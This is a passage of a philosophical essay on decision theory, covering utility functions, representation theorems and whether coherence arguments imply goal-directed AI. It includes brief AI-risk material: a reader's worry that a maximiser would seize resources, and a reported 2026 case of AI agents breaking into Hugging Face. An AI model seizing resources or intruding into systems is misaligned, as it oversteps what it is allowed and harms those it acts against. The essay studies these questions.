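Suppose the flatmate tries to describe the same two mornings with decision theory. If the outcomes are just "Johanna drinks coffee" and "Johanna drinks tea", she preferred coffee to tea on the first day and tea to coffee on the second. No utility function can give each drink a higher number than the other. He can't call her indifferent, because on both days she would have gone to a little trouble to get the drink she chose. Unless he says that her preferences changed or that she acted against them, he has to describe the outcomes in more detail. He might need to include how good the coffee is, whether the milk is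 running low, and whether she has a meeting, is late, or is trying to impress a tea drinker.

Thoma calls such outcomes fine-grained. Decision theorists need them because people's choices are rarely consistent under simpler descriptions. The flatmate's explanation mentions only coarse-grained things, such as tasting coffee and staying calm. A mentalist therefore has to say that Thoma has an attitude to the whole package of coffee on a morning with no meeting, when there is enough milk, and so on, and that decision theory describes this attitude.

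Thoma thinks that even if the agent has such an attitude, it would explain very little. She imagines watching a child swap cards that show mythical creatures. If we ask the child why she took a certain card and she says "because I preferred it", we will suspect her of mocking us. We wanted to know whether it completes a set, helps her in a game or is prettier than the old one. Listing every feature of the card wouldn't help, because we still wouldn't know which features she chose it for and which she put up with. We could find out by watching more swaps. If she keeps giving up pretty cards for powerful ones, she probably wants to win. This inference starts from her choices, so a behaviourist can make it just as well as a mentalist.

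Thoma then argues that mentalism leaves out many ordinary choices. On a normal morning, half asleep, she thinks of coffee and makes some. She has never considered the fine-grained outcome, and as far as she can tell she has no attitude to it. But her choices are consistent, because she would have made tea if she'd had a meeting. A behaviourist can give her a utility function, while a mentalist would have to invent a state of mind for it to measure. Researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons, whose minds presumably work differently from ours.

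A mentalist might answer that decision theory is only about intentional or rational choice, and that half-asleep choices don't count. Thoma replies that she makes the coffee intentionally, because she likes the taste. Coffee takes five minutes longer than tea, so a useful model may have to include in the outcome that she will leave the house later, even though she doesn't intend to. The choice can also be rational. If her liking for coffee outweighs her worries about caffeine, drinking it best serves her desires, whether or not she stopped to weigh them.

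The same argument applies to both utilities and probabilities, because in these models they are assigned to the same fine-grained outcomes. Thoma concludes that decision theory can help us find folk-psychological explanations by revealing patterns in people's choices, and that it does this best if we don't also treat its numbers as states of mind.

### Testing the argument

A mentalist is most likely to resist the part of Thoma's argument about the sleepy coffee drinker. Something in Thoma would stop her from making coffee before a meeting, and a mentalist can call it unconscious weighing. Thoma accepts that description but thinks the weighing could lead straight to a choice, without producing an attitude toward the whole outcome. If so, the extra attitude adds nothing to the explanation.

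But a behaviourist's preferences include choices that Thoma would make as well as those she does make. If it is true on an ordinary morning that she would make tea before a meeting, some lasting fact about her must make it true. One could call that fact her fine-grained preference, even if it consists only of her simpler desires and a habit of acting on the right one. That preference could still exist even though, as Thoma's card example shows, citing it would be a poor explanation.

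Weakness of will is a harder case for Thoma. She argues that choices are as good a guide to someone's desires as mental preferences are, because the two differ only when people act against their preferences, and then the preference doesn't explain what they did. Suppose that Mara thinks everything over at ten to six and decides that going home would be best. Then a customer who writes a lot of reviews comes in, and she stays. Her friend would say that she stayed even though she thought it better to go. This ordinary folk explanation mentions Mara's verdict on the evening as a whole. If we count whatever she chose as what she preferred, we leave out the conflict her friend is describing. Thoma allows that people who deliberate thoroughly may form such verdicts, so the example doesn't refute her, but mentalism has an advantage in explaining what Mara did.

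The behaviourist reading also depends on what people believe. If someone switches the labels on two jars, Mara may hand over the wrong cream. Her preferences haven't changed, but we can see this only if we describe her options as she understood them. Thoma concedes this. A behaviourist can do without desires, but he needs some idea of what people believe about their options before he can tell whether their choices are consistent.

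### Different minds behind the same choices

Mentalists might still hope to infer from people's preferences what they believe and want. Savage's theorem derives unique probabilities and utilities from preferences, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale, but only if we assume that the agent has probabilities and maximises expected utility. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, shows that without this assumption the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

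For example, with an even chance of finishing in time, Mara valued mixing the cream at 7 and sending the man away at 6. Now suppose that her degrees of belief are really the squares of the probabilities, so she believes to degree 0.25 each that she will and that she won't finish in time. These aren't probabilities, because they add up to 0.5 instead of 1. Suppose also that she takes the square root of each degree of belief before multiplying it by the utility. She then values mixing the cream at √0.25 × 10 + √0.25 × 4, which is again 7.

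The square root always undoes the squaring, so this Mara makes the same choices as the original one in every situation, and we can't tell from her preferences which of the two she is. But she isn't maximising expected utility. If she used her squared beliefs without taking square roots, mixing the cream would be worth only 3.5, and she would send the man away.

A natural response is that both descriptions refer to the same state of mind, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) attributes this view to Zynda himself. On this view, only what all the descriptions share is real, and they share only a ranking of events by likelihood. Mara may think that finishing in time is more likely than rain, but it makes no sense to say that she thinks it much more likely, or that she is more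 confident of it than her assistant is.

Meacham and Weisberg think we give up too much if we keep only the order of a person's confidence in different claims. Most people would decide immediately whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. They would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The likely reason is that the gap in confidence is much larger in the first choice, but someone who keeps only the order can't use the size of the gap to explain the difference.

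Meacham and Weisberg also argue that preferences don't settle what someone believes and wants, even if we ignore alternative rules. They imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, yet he goes on acting to keep her safe. The theorem would still assign him his old probabilities and utilities. The objection that no mind could work like this would be a further claim about psychology that needs its own evidence.

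Meacham and Weisberg dispute the claim that the numbers describe what real people believe and want. They point out that many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though the saving is $10 in both cases. We could say that these people especially enjoy a large percentage discount. But if we put every impulse and habit into the utility function, it stops measuring what people want and becomes whatever is left of their preferences after we account for their beliefs.

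We could claim only that the numbers are roughly right, but this would give up the precision that made the theorem attractive. Folk psychology already includes the rough truth that people risk more on things they are surer of. Or we could say that the numbers would be right for anyone whose preferences obeyed the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that human preferences reliably break the axioms, so we have no evidence about what such a person's mind would be like.

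The last option is to define "utility" as whatever number the theorem assigns. This makes the numbers correct by definition, but it gives us no reason to think they have anything to do with desire. It also means that people whose preferences break the axioms have no utilities. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that representation theorems can't serve as an account of what belief and desire are. They prefer to start from the folk notions of confidence and desire and let psychologists refine them. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* also disputes an argument, associated with Lewis, that an interpreter could use such theorems to work out what someone believes and desires from physical facts alone.

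A behaviourist can accept most of this, since he never claimed to be describing anyone's mind, but it weakens the advice he can give. Suppose a glass of old whisky would best satisfy Jones's desires, but he pours it down the sink. His preferences may still fit those of a puritan who maximises expected utility, in which case he has broken none of the axioms. The behaviourist can only tell Jones to choose as if he were maximising something. Meacham and Weisberg point out that this adds nothing to telling him to obey the axioms, so the advice does not depend on the theorem.

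### Starting from beliefs and desires

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, takes an agent's probabilities and utilities as given and asks what she ought to prefer, instead of following the usual practice of deriving them from her preferences. On Easwaran's approach we can criticise Jones, because Jones's desires are not just a summary of what he does.

Easwaran then has to explain why anyone should choose by expected utility. A common answer is that doing so gives better results in the long run. If Mara faced the choice about the cream every evening for years, mixing it whenever that had the higher average utility would almost certainly serve her better than the alternative. Easwaran objects that a good series of choices can contain bad ones. He adds that nobody makes infinitely many choices, so even a long series could turn out badly. We would still need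 a reason to prefer a high chance of a good total to a small chance of a wonderful one.

He instead builds the ordering in steps. He starts with a few cases where an agent clearly ought to prefer one option to another, then adds cases where she ought to be indifferent. If she ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, she ought to prefer A to C.

For example, suppose that Mara likes dinner with her brother better than the cinema, the cinema better than reading, and reading better than stocktaking. She can let a fair coin decide her evening in one of two ways:

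| Option | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Dinner | Reading |
| C | Stocktaking | Cinema |

Neither A nor C is better on both heads and tails. But suppose option B is C with its results swapped, so that heads means the cinema and tails means stocktaking. The coin is fair, so she should be indifferent between B and C. A is better than B on both heads and tails, so she should prefer A to B, and therefore A to C.

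With some further assumptions, Easwaran recovers every preference that standard expected utility theory requires, and some that it doesn't. He checks at each stage that the new preferences are consistent with the earlier ones, whereas Savage has to assume consistency from the start. The ordering can stay incomplete, so it can describe someone who finds life in the army and life in the priesthood too different to compare. Easwaran claims only to have shown that his alternative has advantages, not to have refuted the orthodox view.

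His method avoids the problem that Meacham and Weisberg raise because it never tries to recover beliefs and desires from preferences, but this means we need to know them in advance. In the example we only needed Mara's ranking of four evenings and her belief that the coin is fair, which a friend could easily know. If she instead had to choose between a coin toss for dinner or stocktaking and a coin toss for the cinema or reading, we would also need to know whether she prefers dinner to the cinema by more than she prefers reading to stocktaking. Easwaran's theory gives us no way to learn this from her choices.

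## Whether either description rules out any behaviour

A description of what Mara wants helps us predict what she will do only if it rules out some of the things she might do. In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that utility functions rule out nothing, because every behaviour fits some utility function. Others had noticed this before him, but his version became the best known among AI safety researchers.

Shah imagined a robot that does nothing but twitch. Write π for its policy, which gives the robot's next movement in every situation. Call a history faithful if the robot always moves in it as π prescribes. Now let

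U(h) = 1 if the history h is faithful, and U(h) = 0 if it is not.

If the robot follows π, the history will be faithful whatever happens in the rest of the world, so the robot's expected utility is 1. No policy can do better, and any policy that might make the robot move differently does worse. The twitching robot therefore maximises expected utility.

We can do the same for Mara. She refused to hand over the sleeping tablets, so we assign a utility of 1 to the histories in which she refuses. If she had handed them over, we would have assigned 1 to the histories in which she hands them over. If we know only that Mara maximises the expected value of some utility function, then, we can't rule out anything she might do at the counter.

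The utility function has to assign the 1 to the history as a whole. Suppose the robot instead got a point for each correct movement, and its third twitch would tip it off a table and break it. If it twitches, it finishes with three points. If it lies still at the third step, it misses a point but survives, and by the fifth step it has four. A robot that twitched itself off the table would therefore not be maximising its score. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction raised this problem with Shah. The solution is to give the robot no further points once it departs from its policy.

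Another reader worried that such a robot might still be dangerous, because it would seize resources to make sure it could keep twitching. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might do that, but Shah's robot could be a random number generator wired to some motors. If it breaks down on Thursday, the faithful history includes that breakdown, so the robot has no reason to prevent it.

Shah was arguing against the claim that highly capable AI systems will be expected utility maximisers and are therefore dangerous. If the twitching robot is one too, then being an expected utility maximiser can't be what makes a system dangerous. He thought the danger came from goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that intuitively seems aimed at something. He also thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, but that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't support this prediction.

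### Moments and histories

Earlier we found that no utility function fits Mara's preferences about the prize draw when the outcomes are described as one week's holiday, two weeks' holiday and nothing. If the outcomes are whole histories, a week she wins outright differs from a week she gets by giving up a spin of the wheel. She can then value them differently, and her preferences no longer conflict with the axioms.

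Utility functions could rule out some behaviour if we assigned utilities only to states of the world at a single moment. The professor who trades his way back to his original contract would then be making a mistake under any function that gives more money a higher utility, because he ends up with the same contract and $60 less. We would also have to exclude the function that gives every state the same utility, because any behaviour maximises it.

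But people care about more than momentary states. A walker who wants to climb a mountain doesn't want a helicopter to put her on the summit, even though she would end up in the same place. Nobody values a song for the sound it makes at one instant. Shah also saw no reason to assume that an AI system would care only about states.

Abram Demski suggested a form of utility function that lies between these extremes. We slide a window along the history, score whatever is visible through it at each position, and add up the scores. If the window is one step long, this is what AI researchers call a reward function. If it is three minutes long, we can score a song. Such a function rules out some behaviour because the scoring rule is the same at every position. For example, with a one-minute window we can reward the robot for twitching, but we can't reward it for twitching at 3:17 and lying still at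 3:18 unless something in view, such as a clock, distinguishes the two minutes.

No fixed window is long enough for everything people care about, though. Mara might open early for a customer who did her a favour last year. A window long enough to include the favour lets us represent more of her values, but it also allows more arbitrary patterns of behaviour.

### Three mornings

A theorist can remove a cycle by counting one option as two. James Dreier (1996) argues in *Rational Preference* that nobody could therefore reveal intransitive preferences by her behaviour. Suppose Mara chooses coffee over tea on Monday, tea over juice on Tuesday, and juice over coffee on Wednesday. We could count Monday's tea and Tuesday's tea as different options because they were offered on different days, or because she had drunk coffee the morning before the second. We could even describe one as tea when coffee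 was available and the other as tea when juice was. If we describe her options this finely, she never faces the same one twice, so no series of choices can show that her preferences are inconsistent.

Dreier suggests asking Mara. If she says that tea is the same to her whatever the day, her preferences are inconsistent. This works only if we accept evidence other than her choices, which strict behaviourists do not.

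Pettit's rule, that we should separate outcomes only by qualities the agent cares about, needs the same kind of evidence. According to *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017), standard decision theory assumes that the description of a choice already captures everything relevant to the agent, so it does not address whether that description is legitimate. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) criticises theorists who redescribe outcomes to protect requirements such as transitivity from counterexamples.

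We can't tell whether Mara has made an inconsistent choice until we know what she cares about. People usually work that out with folk psychology, so it matters whether folk psychology rules out more behaviour than utility theory does.

### A belief and a desire for anything

Suppose Mara hands the man an empty jar. She may have wanted to cheat him, or she may have wanted to serve him and believed the jar was full. Almost any desire fits the act if we are free to choose the belief that goes with it, and vice versa. We can also say that she simply wanted to hand over an empty jar, which is Shah's construction in ordinary words.

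In later work, Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. We can take the intentional stance towards anything, but doing so is often pointless. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) give the example of a falling stone in *Agents and Devices*. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly.

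Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance makes sense. Orseau and his colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because describing its mechanism ("if the room is too cold, start heating") is about as simple as describing its goal ("keep the room close to the set temperature"). They contrast it with the part of the go-playing program AlphaGo that picks a move without searching ahead. The mechanism of that part is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but we can say in a few words that it wants to win at go.

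On Dennett's approach, it is enough that the intentional stance helps us to predict behaviour. Bennett also requires that no single mechanism produces the behaviour, and he argues that even many mechanisms working towards one result would not be enough by themselves. He imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, these are exactly the cities Joe knows whose governments use a ward system. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" is true of all forty, but it doesn't explain any of his hatreds or give us reason to expect him to hate the next such city he visits.

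Similarly, an animal might by luck have forty mechanisms that each help it to catch rabbits. We could say that it wants rabbits, but we couldn't use this to predict a forty-first way of catching them. Bennett thinks that saying this explains something only if there is a reason the animal has all these mechanisms. One possible reason is that evolution kept them because they helped the animal's ancestors to catch rabbits, in which case it has probably kept others too. Another is that the animal learns from experience, so if it wants rabbits, we can expect it to pick up new ways of getting them.

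Shah's utility function has the same fault as the claim about Joe. We built it from the robot's past behaviour, so it fits all of it but doesn't help us predict how the robot will twitch next.

Bennett also needed a way to choose between explanations when several fit. When a monkey gives a warning cry, it may want the others to climb a tree, or it may want them to believe that a leopard is near. He would credit the monkey with a thought about the others' beliefs only if nothing less sophisticated explained every occasion on which it gives that cry. If it also cries when the others are already in the trees, "it wants them to climb" no longer covers every case. But "it wants them to be in the trees" does, and is still less sophisticated than the belief explanation.

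### What a goal costs

Demski suggested a broadly similar repair for utility theory. He agreed with Ngo that the theory alone doesn't constrain what we should expect, and proposed adding a simplicity prior, which gives simpler explanations more weight before we look at the evidence. We then compare explanations that combine a simple utility function and simple beliefs against explanations that use a simple policy.

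A stylised case shows how this works. Suppose Mara's assistant delivers prescriptions by bicycle, and someone has noted whether he turned left or right at twenty junctions. If the turns follow no pattern, a list of them takes 20 bits, one for each turn. We could instead describe where he is going and how he gets there, with invented but convenient costs:

| Part of the description | Bits |
| --- | --- |
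| Goal: the hospital, one of eight landmarks | 3 |
| Map of the streets | 6 |
| Planner: take the shortest route | 4 |
| Total | 13 |

A common simplicity prior gives a description of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Both descriptions reproduce all twenty turns, so the evidence doesn't favour either. The goal takes 13 bits to describe and the utility function takes 20, so the odds for the goal are 2⁻¹³ to 2⁻²⁰, or 128 to 1.

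Shah's utility function does badly on this test. Writing it down takes the whole list of turns plus a few bits to turn the list into a utility function, so it is longer than the list and predicts nothing more. But a goal isn't always the best description. If all twenty turns had been to the right, the policy "always turn right" might take 4 bits and would beat the goal by 512 to 1.

The goal also helps us predict what the assistant will do in new situations. The list has no entry for the twenty-first junction, so it leaves left and right equally likely. With the goal and the map, we expect the assistant to take the turn that leads to the hospital, or another street if that one is closed.

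A real map would take thousands of bits to describe, more than a goal could save over a list of twenty turns. But we need to describe the map only once, however many deliveries there are. Ten deliveries of twenty turns each take 200 bits as a list. If each delivery goes to one of the eight landmarks, ten goals plus the example's map and planner, counted once, take 40 bits. The method also allows for mistakes. If one of the original twenty turns was wrong, noting which one takes about 4.3 bits, and the odds for the goal fall from 128:1 to about 6:1.

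Demski used this idea to restate utility theory's claim about the world: highly capable agents will tend to behave in ways we can explain with simple utility functions. He admitted that the usual money-pump arguments don't support this claim, and he wasn't sure what would. Ngo agreed that simple goals and simple pictures of the world often predict behaviour better than simple policies, but he took this as support for the folk theory. The example partly supports him, since "he is going to the hospital" is a goal in ordinary words, and we needed utilities only in the trivial sense that arriving is better than not arriving.

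### Printing "twitch"

Ronny Fernandez had made a similar proposal in 2019 in a reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepted that every system maximises some utility function, but asked when it is a good idea to model a system that way. A program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and picked the action with the best consequences according to Shah's utility function would be longer and no more accurate. A chess program's moves, however, are usually easier to predict by asking what we would do if we were trying to win than by working through its code by hand. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by modelling it as an expected utility maximiser.

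He adds that the details of expected utility may not matter much. It may be enough that we can usefully describe the system as having something like preferences and a reasonably accurate picture of the world, which is very close to the folk account.

Shah replied that this can't support an argument for AI risk if the best model means the best one for a particular person. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best as having goals, but they needn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. The shortest-program version avoids this example because it doesn't depend on how much the observer knows about computers. Another reader pointed out that this version is hard to use. To check whether a proposed AI system would deceive us, we would have to work out how it behaves and compare that with how various utility maximisers behave, and by then we would already know whether it deceives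 us.

### Balloons and walls

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. They made a triangle move around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and asked whether it was more likely to be an agent or what they call a device. A device responds only to what is in the square ahead of it and to its own last move. An agent wants one of the four balloons and usually takes a best step towards it, but sometimes makes a mistake. They began with even odds and updated them by how well each kind of description predicted the triangle's moves. Their results amount to these odds:

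| What the triangle did | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The third result shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a device would have been unlikely to get there. In another test the triangle followed the walls, and the rule "turn right at a wall" explained its path much better than a desire to avoid them. The device description did better when the triangle changed course from one balloon to another, but once the researchers allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description was far better.

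The method therefore rules out some descriptions, but it covered only four goals and a narrow class of devices. The distinction between agents and devices weakens if a device can be any computer program, because one such program contains a goal, a map and a planner and uses them to compute each turn. Describing the cyclist as a device then takes about 13 bits plus the code that connects these parts, which may be less than the 20 bits for the list. In general, describing an agent as a device never takes more bits than describing it as an agent, plus that fixed amount of code.

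Orseau and his colleagues suggest penalising computing time as well as length. But if devices are penalised for planning and agents are not, everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. They present the resulting probability as subjective, and it does depend on such choices about what to penalise.

### The cyclist who hates hospitals

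Even if we are sure that the cyclist has a goal, we may not be able to identify it by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that we already know a person's entire policy, so further observation would add nothing. They write the policy as π = p(R). The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and the planner p, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns those rewards into actions. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

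All of these accounts fit the cyclist equally well:

- He wants to reach the hospital and takes the best turn at every junction.
- He wants to avoid the hospital and takes the worst turn for this at every junction.
- He wants nothing, and his planner produces these turns whatever the rewards are.
- At each junction he wants to make exactly the turn he makes.

The second account differs from the first by only two small changes, a reversed goal and a reversed planner. If each change adds one bit to the description, the odds favour the first account by 4 to 1. Watching more deliveries won't change these odds, because both accounts predict the same turn everywhere. The fourth account applies Shah's construction one step at a time.

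Armstrong and Mindermann show that accounts like the last two are among the simplest that fit a policy, in any reasonable programming language. The reason is the same as for devices. Any sensible account can be used to compute the policy, so a short program for the account gives us a short program for the policy, and attaching an empty goal to that takes very little extra code.

They also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a real person is considerably longer than these degenerate ones, because it would have to describe the person's errors in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

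The difference between the two accounts matters a great deal if we want to help the cyclist, though not if we only want to predict where he will turn. A friend with a car should drive him to the hospital on the first account and away from it on the second. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, whatever a helper does, some possible reward function makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss, and watching the person can't rule that function out.

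People do agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't come from observation alone. Lewis's principle of charity is one such assumption, and folk psychology includes many more, so Mara's friends would never seriously consider that she has spent years trying to be late and failing. A utility function with a simplicity prior includes none of these assumptions. The triangle on the grid posed no such problem because the researchers had assumed that it had one of only four goals and a planner that usually picks a best step.

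The shared assumptions have limits too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about the rational choice in some standard decision problems, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

### Conflicts inside the agent

Simplicity is a way to choose between descriptions of an agent by looking only at its behaviour. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that what happens inside the agent also matters. She accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, but thinks this shows very little, because a fact about an agent can make some behaviour much less likely without making it impossible.

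She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for roughly what the user could have had for $5. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it actually prefers having a membership, getting a better one and keeping money, and weighs these preferences inconsistently across comparisons, it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this and change its preferences, it has a reason to do so, and it will probably behave differently afterwards.

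Grace illustrates the difference with two parked cars. In the first, a couple sit happily together. In the second, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

This reply depends on the mentalist reading, on which preferences exist inside the agent. A behaviourist could say only that the two cars would behave differently if the couples had more time. On the mentalist reading, Shah's construction shows only that an observer can always make up a consistent set of preferences, which the agent may not have.

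Grace also expects agents that remove their inconsistencies to become more goal-directed. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. It will then waste less and so have more effect on the world. She thinks this process would rarely produce something like the twitching robot, though someone could build one on purpose.

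She doesn't claim that the pressure is strong. Human preferences are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, gives some conditions for the pressure to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its preferences, the likely losses must be large enough to be worth preventing, and the agent must want to prevent them. The argument doesn't clearly apply to an agent with no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

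### What training selects for

In 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on Shah's essay that it misses how the original argument works. He relied on the earlier point about money pumps, that training an AI system on its results penalises it for going round in circles. Evolution did the same to animals, which is why most of them act as if they had ranked desires. One can always invent a system that overwhelmingly prefers the history in which it goes round in circles, but training would remove that preference. Yudkowsky thought this was why AI agents were able to break into the company Hugging Face that year, which they could not have done if they had arbitrary preferences about each small decision.

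Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts, that the agent cares about outcomes and that a highly capable agent that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously. Yudkowsky's point about training is a good reason to believe the first part, but it is an additional premise about how people build AI systems and doesn't follow from the theorems. The commenter expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, and objected only to leaving the premise unstated, because someone might be able to build a system for which it is false.

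He gave the example of a school class that runs a pretend stock market. If no students care about ending up with the most play money, and all want the share prices to form rude numbers, nobody will take obvious opportunities for profit. Someone else answered that students who trade like this will soon run out of play money, and those who trade consistently will then set the prices. That is true if at least a few students care about the money and the teacher doesn't hand out more. Whether training has the same effect on an AI system depends on what its developers score.

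## Rules an agent will not break

Mara's rule about prescriptions takes one sentence to state, but it is one of the goals that Richard Ngo thought became very complicated when written as utilities. Such goals are deontological, meaning they require following rules whatever the results.

Abram Demski replied that deontological ethics labels acts as good or bad, so a rule like Mara's is essentially a policy. He also thought that people can copy rules more easily than reasoning about consequences, and that someone who follows rules is easier to trust because she is more predictable.

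"If there is no valid prescription, refuse" predicts what Mara does at the counter, but her rule also leads her to do other things. She telephones the surgery when a signature looks odd, and she locks the cabinet when she goes to lunch. If surgeries switched to electronic prescriptions, she would find out how to check those. Her rule explains many different acts, as does her goal of serving customers. It differs from most goals to avoid something in what she would do to stop other people from breaking it.

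### One breach to prevent two

Suppose a man without a prescription asks Mara for a packet of sleeping tablets. If she gives him one, he will go home, but if she refuses, she knows he will get a packet from each of two other pharmacists across town. Someone who merely had a strong aversion to pharmacists supplying the tablets without a prescription would give him the packet, because one breach is better than two. Mara refuses because her rule is a deontological constraint, which forbids a kind of act even when doing it would have better results.

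The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a parallel case, in which most people think that Abe shouldn't break a promise even to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. We can't explain this just by saying that broken promises are bad, because two broken promises are worse than one. Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) recounts Robert Nozick's similar argument that if we simply aimed to minimise violations of rights, we would have to kill one innocent person to stop someone else from killing two. Nozick held that rights are instead side constraints, which limit what we may do in pursuit of our aims.

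To write Mara's rule as a utility function, then, we have to treat her own breaches differently from her colleagues'. We can do this by penalizing only histories in which Mara herself breaks the rule, but it is harder to decide how large the penalty should be.

### The price of a breach

Suppose that Mara breaks her rule if she fills a forged prescription, even by mistake, and that serving a customer is worth 1 to her. If the penalty for a breach is 1,000 and a prescription has probability p of being forged, filling it has an expected utility of 1 − 1,000p, and refusing has a utility of 0. She fills it whenever p is below 0.1%.

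That may be about right for a careful pharmacist. But with the same numbers she would knowingly hand over tablets without any prescription for a benefit worth more than 1,000, such as a customer's offer to pay off her mortgage. We could raise the penalty to a million so that the mortgage no longer tempts her, but then she would refuse an ordinary customer if the chance of a forgery were more than one in a million. In general, if she accepts a risk p of breaking the rule for a benefit b, she must be willing to break it knowingly for any benefit larger than b/p.

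With an infinite penalty, no benefit is large enough to justify breaking the rule. But any option with some chance of a breach then has an expected utility of minus infinity, so Mara must treat filling a neat prescription from a surgery she knows as no better than filling one written in crayon. If every option carries some risk, perhaps because her assistant might make a mistake while she is out, they are all equally bad and the function can't help her choose. A commenter on the forum post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* raised a similar objection, that a rule overrides every lesser consideration unless the agent can be completely certain she isn't breaking it.

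A lexical ranking avoids treating all risks alike. We rank Mara's options by the chance of a breach and use her other utilities only to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. She now prefers the neat prescription to the crayon one. But exact ties almost never happen. Suppose she has time for only one of two customers. The first needs an inhaler, with a 0.0011% chance that the prescription is forged, and the second wants a medicated shampoo, with a 0.0010% chance. She must serve the second customer, because a one-in-a-million difference in risk outweighs any benefit. If sending both customers away is even safer, she must do that.

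The infinite penalty and the lexical ranking both violate the continuity axiom, because Mara would not accept any chance of a breach, however small, in exchange for something else she wants.

### Tonight's breach and tomorrow's

Mara might also have to choose between breaking her rule once and breaking it twice. Suppose that if she refuses the man tonight, he will send his two brothers tomorrow, when she will be tired and will give in to both. Giving him one packet tonight would prevent this. If each of her breaches lowers her utility by 1,000, she should hand it over. If she follows her rule strictly, she will refuse tonight and try to refuse tomorrow as well.

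We could make the penalty depend on the time, so that tonight she counts only tonight's breaches and tomorrow she counts only tomorrow's. The same commenter objected that she would then need a new utility function at almost every moment, so no stable "Kantian utility function" could represent her. Her aims would also conflict. Tonight she would accept £5 to promise the brothers their packets, because tomorrow's breaches don't yet matter to her, but tomorrow she would pay much more to get out of the promise.

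Alternatively, we could keep one function and let each day's breaches count a tenth as much as those of the day before. Tonight's breach would lower utility by 1,000 and tomorrow's two would lower it by 200 together, so she would refuse the man. Her aims would no longer conflict, because the relative weight of any two days stays the same as time passes. But she would break the rule tonight to prevent eleven breaches tomorrow, and a breach next week would hardly matter to her.

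Shah's construction would reproduce Mara's refusals exactly, but only by copying her policy into the utility function. The penalty for a breach takes one line to write, but Ngo was right that the rule gets complicated, because it has to specify whose breach counts, when it counts and how much risk is acceptable. When Mara says "I won't do it", everyone understands that she means her own act and that she won't weigh a breach tonight against one tomorrow.

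### Turning rules into rankings

Moral philosophers have a similar debate about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. To consequentialise another theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which the same acts are right according to consequentialism. For example, if a theory requires people to keep the Ten Commandments, we rank outcomes in which the agent keeps them above outcomes in which she doesn't.

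James Dreier described the general method in 1993. We take the features of an act that a theory counts as relevant and treat them as features of the act's consequences. If the theory absolutely forbids breaking promises, broken promises get a "lexically prior negative weight". Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that the method works for any plausible theory. To handle Abe's case, consequentialisers usually let the ranking of outcomes vary from person to person. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his and the other two break theirs, though a bystander has no good reason to prefer it.

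Brown set out to show exactly which theories resist this treatment. He represents a moral theory by the options it permits each agent to choose from each set of possible worlds. He proves that a single ranking of worlds gives the same verdicts only if the theory meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: which worlds are right to choose doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
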